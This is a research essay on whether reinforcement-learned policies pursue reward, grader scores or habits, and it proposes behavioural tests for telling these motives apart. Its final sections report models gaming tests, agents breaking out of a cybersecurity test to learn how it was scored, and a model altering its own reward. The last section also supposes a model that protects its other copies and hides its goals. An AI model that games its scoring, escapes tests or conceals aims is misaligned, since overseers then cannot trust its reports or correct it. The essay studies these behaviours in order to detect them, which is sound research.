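Policies with different motives can earn the same reward, so high reward alone doesn't show which motive training has produced. A carpenter who lays good foundations may want a high mark today, the highest total mark for the job, or a house that stands. The carpenter may also have none of these aims and lay good foundations only because doing so has gone well before.

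### Habits without a horizon

Alex Turner defends a version of this last possibility in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but no earlier reward has strengthened a tendency to act on that fact.

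Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because it selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

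If this is right, a policy may have no single time horizon. A coding agent might have one habit of running the tests before it submits its work, which helps ten turns later, and another of ending a conversation as soon as the user sounds satisfied. The agent would look far-sighted in some situations and short-sighted in others, though neither habit contains a time limit. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also allows for this, since it says that a system can have motivations without a coherent long-term goal.

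Turner limits the argument to policy gradient methods, in which the agent doesn't search for actions with high predicted reward. The essay also includes some evidence against its argument. Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Humans probably learn partly by reinforcement, so at least one such process seems to produce some concern for reward. Turner has since come to think that reward-seeking is more likely than the essay suggested, partly because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur early in training and training can strengthen them.

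Reinforcement learning doesn't always make behaviour more rigid. Its effect depends partly on which actions the policy happens to try. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines small language models that learned a puzzle by imitating an ideal player. Before reinforcement learning, the models switched to a new action after a failure about as often as the ideal player did. Whether reinforcement learning on outcomes then made them switch less often depended on how often the right action already succeeded and how much experience of those successes the training provided.

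### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers can also look inside a trained network. The most detailed work of this kind is on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The networks in these studies learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which means nobody gave them a model of how moves change the board. In principle, they could have learned only a stored reaction to each kind of position.

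In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the plans they read from it became more accurate.

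A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The player then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which layer they changed. With patterns from random probes of similar strength, it did so in 28 to 34 per cent. For routes along which the player pushed a box, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent, and 4 to 32 per cent with random probes.

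Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on harder, standard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. Changing the network's activity redirected a push in 49 per cent of cases on average. The figure was 82.5 per cent when they counted a case as a success if they could redirect the push in any of the three other directions without obviously ruining the level. When they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. A stored sequence of moves would not explain this.

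The network also gave up quick rewards. It earned 1 for putting a box on a target, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. It could solve some levels only with six extra steps of thinking time. On those levels, it waited to place the first box when it had the extra time, but otherwise tended to place it about four steps too early. It also learned to gain time by walking in circles before touching a box. A four-step circle reduces the reward by 0.4, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the final 10 by more than four percentage points, ignoring the other rewards. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

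The 2024 study found no sign that the network compared the values of competing plans, but *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found something closer to such a comparison. It traced the plans to particular parts of the network, called path channels. A high value at a square in one of these channels means that a box there should move in the channel's direction. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and obstacles send negative values back along a path until it disappears. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing that of 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

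These values resemble estimates of how good each move is, but they leave out the penalty for each step, which makes the return from a 20-step path 1 lower than from a 10-step path. The network usually takes the shorter path anyway, because it tends to connect a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths. So a policy can act almost exactly as if it were maximising return without calculating the return, which gives the habits view some support even in a network that clearly plans.

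### What a plan leaves open

The Sokoban results are good evidence that model-free training can produce more than stored reactions, but they are much weaker evidence about motive. The network repeats its calculations several times before each move, and in doing so it forms a plan for dozens of later moves. A policy that cared only about the score of its next push would need such a plan to predict that score, and a policy that cared about the whole level would need one too. Apart from the effects of discounting, both would make the same push.

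A network that predicts box movements 50 steps ahead might still give up nothing for the sake of the next level, so the length of its plans doesn't show how far ahead its concern extends. We also can't tell whether it is pursuing reward or boxes on targets, because its only input is a picture of the board. If the researchers set every reward to zero and stopped training, it would go on solving puzzles in either case.

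A further difficulty is that language models may contain a good forecast and not act on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models find a way across a small grid and shop on a simulated website. They trained probes to read the relative value of the available actions from the models' internal activity. On the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of situations, and the reverse happened in less than 2 per cent. In the shop, the corresponding figures were 40 to 44 per cent and 8 to 13 per cent.

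Luo and colleagues then shifted the models' internal activity along the natural difference between good and bad actions. This raised one model's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452, so the information could influence choices even though it often didn't. The models had not been trained specifically for either task, and reinforcement learning might have connected their forecasts to their choices. But the results show that finding a forecast inside a model is not enough to call the model forecast-maximising.

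*Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws a related distinction between information about future words that a probe can read and places in a network where changing that information changes the output. It finds that such places appear only in models of particular sizes and designs, and that good probe results don't guarantee that a model has them.

### Taking away the value of the outcome

Psychologists faced much the same problem with animals, and developed a test called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for instance by feeding the rat until it is full or, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes, by pairing the food with an injection that makes the rat ill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer brings food, so the rat can't learn anything new from the results. It should press less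 if it was pressing to get the food, and keep pressing if it was doing so out of habit.

*Predictive representations* (2024), a review of research on how brains and machines predict the future, reports that rats tend to stop after moderate training and carry on after extensive training. Researchers often compare habits to the cached values of model-free learning. A cached value stores how much reward an action has produced in the past, but not what the reward was, so it stays high after the reward has lost its worth. But *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have more recently questioned this comparison and linked habits to repetition itself.

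In the take-or-build task, taking earns 1 and a finished building earns 3. The experimenter could devalue the reward by announcing that finished buildings no longer earn any, or devalue the building itself by keeping the reward at 3 and warning that somebody will demolish every building as soon as it is finished. Suppose building succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the policy can't learn during the test.

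| Policy | Buildings earn nothing | Buildings earn 3 but won't stand |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of building | Builds | Builds |
| Follows an old forecast of reward | Builds | Builds |
| Wants buildings that stand | Builds | Has no reason to build |
| Wants return on the action | Takes | Builds |
| Wants reward on the episode | Takes | Builds |

Either change alone could mislead. A policy that keeps building without reward may do so out of habit, because of an outdated forecast, or out of a real interest in buildings. Only the second change can distinguish a real interest from the other two explanations. If learning continued, the outdated forecast would fade.

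The test can't distinguish a desire for return on the action from a desire for reward on the episode, because policies with either desire respond identically. It is most useful for checking whether a policy responds to an outcome's current value at all.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports an experiment fairly close to such a test. The researchers replaced an agent's task and measured how strongly the agent still favoured the action that suited the old one. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthened this preference in all three of their environments. It also reduced the model's attention to the words describing its task. Adding a training objective based on altered tasks weakened the preference and raised success on unfamiliar tasks by 4.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

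These results fit the habits view better than the view that agents always calculate which action will earn the most reward. But replacing a task also changes the instructions, and a model that overlooks the new instructions may be pursuing reward on the task it thinks it has. A cleaner test would change the reward but keep the task the same, confirm that the model had registered the change, and then observe its choice.

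### Moving the penalty

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives a policy 1 reward now and takes away 10 in the next episode. As described, this test separates policies that care about later episodes from policies that don't. Policies that care about only one step and policies that care about the whole current episode would both press the button, so the test can't tell them apart.

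Moving the penalty to the next step of the same episode solves this. The policy has accurate information about which of two training rules applies. One rule credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, so pressing has a return of −9. The other credits each action only with its own reward, so pressing has a return of 1 although it lowers the episode's total by 9.

| Policy | Penalty in the next episode | Penalty at the next step, counted against pressing | Penalty at the next step, not counted against pressing |
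|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate-reward | Presses | Presses | Presses |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | Presses | Refrains | Presses |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Presses | Refrains | Refrains |
| Seeker of reward across episodes | Refrains | Refrains | Refrains |
| Forecast-maximising, if the forecast includes the penalty | Refrains | Refrains | Refrains |

The last column is the important one for per-step motives because it is the only one where the return-on-the-action seeker and the reward-on-the-episode seeker behave differently. The middle column is also necessary, because it separates the return-on-the-action seeker from a policy that seeks only immediate reward. All three columns together still can't distinguish a policy that cares about reward across episodes from one that follows an overseer's long-range forecast. Telling those two apart would require a case where the overseer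 is wrong about the penalty.

The test needs a pair of actions that the motives rank in opposite orders. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses when rewards for intermediate steps lead to the best final outcome. If the intermediate rewards and the final outcome favour different actions, pursuing the rewards makes the outcome worse. If the intermediate rewards are equal, pursuing them only allows a worse outcome. The paper deals with sums of intermediate rewards, but the same distinction applies to the credit for a single action. A return-on-the-action seeker that is indifferent between two actions may choose the one with the higher total by chance or habit, so its choice in a tie doesn't show which motive it has.

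The researcher must also keep the test out of training. If the model practises with the button while training credits each action only with its own reward, it will learn to press the button, whatever its original motive. It would be better to train the model in situations where the motives lead to the same actions, explain the button afterwards, and make no updates to the model during the test.

Even then, refraining has more than one explanation. A policy that cares only about its own step may still refrain if it expects its predecessors to reason as it does. Xu and Hubinger describe another possibility, in which pressing takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000 and the policy doesn't know which step it is at. If it assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, the expected value of pressing is 1 − 10p, so it refrains purely for its own benefit when p is above 10 per cent. Telling the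 policy its step number would remove this explanation if it believed what it was told.

In the comments, Hubinger explains that the original version deliberately lets one episode affect the next. Ordinary training episodes are independent, so a policy's behavior in them doesn't show whether it cares about later episodes. Krueger and colleagues used the same idea in their cooperation test.

### Planting an error in the forecast

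If a policy follows an outside forecast, it should follow the mistakes in that forecast too. This can be tested with a mistake that did not affect training. If a critic overvalues building on clay throughout training, every policy that learns from its grades will learn to build on clay, whatever its motive.

Suppose instead that training never involves clay, and that the researcher afterwards tells the model that building on clay succeeds one time in ten but the grader scores it as if it succeeded eight times in ten. A policy motivated by the score will build, and one motivated by the actual reward will take, as with the unsound ground in the first take-or-build example.

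A policy that builds out of habit would also build, so the researcher should reverse the grader's error as well. If building on sand succeeds eight times in ten but the grader's estimate is one in ten, a policy that pursues the score takes, while one that pursues the reward builds, as does the policy with the habit. What a return-on-the-action seeker does depends on whether the grader's score or the actual reward determines how strongly training reinforces the action. This test shows whether a policy pursues the score or the reward, and the button test shows the span over which it does so.

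A language model that reads about a badly designed grader may do what an AI in a story would do. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None had ruled out that the machine was continuing a familiar kind of text. Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing the model with an identical copy that hasn't had the experience in question. They also consider a change more informative when it results from what happened to the machine than when the text describes it. For the clay test, that would mean letting the model discover the grader's mistakes from the scores of earlier attempts.

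### Score-seeking in current models

Redwood Research describes current models gaming tests, which is one sign of an interest in scores. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test seemed mainly interested in learning how the test was scored.

This is evidence that some models' behaviour responds to scoring, but it doesn't show that they want reward for its own sake. By Turner's definition, a reward optimiser reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can't do both. A model that writes test answers into its code may instead have learned that passing tests is the task. The clearest sign of a reward optimiser would be a model that changed the recorded reward itself. After Anthropic researchers trained a model on increasingly serious ways of gaming its tasks, it altered its own reward only very rarely.

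A model's written reasoning doesn't establish its motive either. "I should do this to get a higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "I want to do well", a phrase repeated from the training text, or part of a plan to use the reward for some other goal.

A simple calculation shows how an interest in scoring could spread during training. Suppose a model's reasoning covers how it will be graded in 1 per cent of its attempts, and that this reasoning raises its success rate from 50 to 70 per cent. The average push towards such reasoning is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. This push is small, and it disappears if the model learns to succeed 70 per cent of the time without reasoning about the grader.

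Suppose that training covers a hundred kinds of task, each with its own useful habits. The policy practises each set of habits in only one attempt out of a hundred, while thinking about the grader can help in every attempt. Varied training therefore favours an interest in scoring well, as long as that interest carries over between tasks better than the habits do. Experiments are needed to test whether this holds for large language models.

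The calculation leaves open whose reward the model would pursue. Much of the text that language models learn from refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one agent. A model might therefore care about reward for every copy, including those in later episodes. Training penalises this only once episodes interact. For example, if one copy is rewarded for reporting another's cheating, a model that protects the other copy loses reward on the present episode. It might then come to care only about the present episode, or it might keep its wider aim and learn to hide it until hiding no longer served that aim.

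None of this evidence isolates a per-step motive, because policies that seek the return on each action and policies that seek reward over the whole episode would game a test in the same way when the only reward comes at the end. Mixtures of habits could also produce much of the behaviour.

Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully give a model control of its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about present reward has no reason not to, even if the developers then decide not to use it. But the model may not believe the developers, and training it to pass the test might teach it to distrust such offers. The test could also separate the two motives if the developers offered a choice like the one facing the agent that could edit its past rewards. The model could add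 either 5 to the reward for its current action or 20 to the rewards for its earlier actions only, and only the reward-on-the-episode seeker would take the 20.
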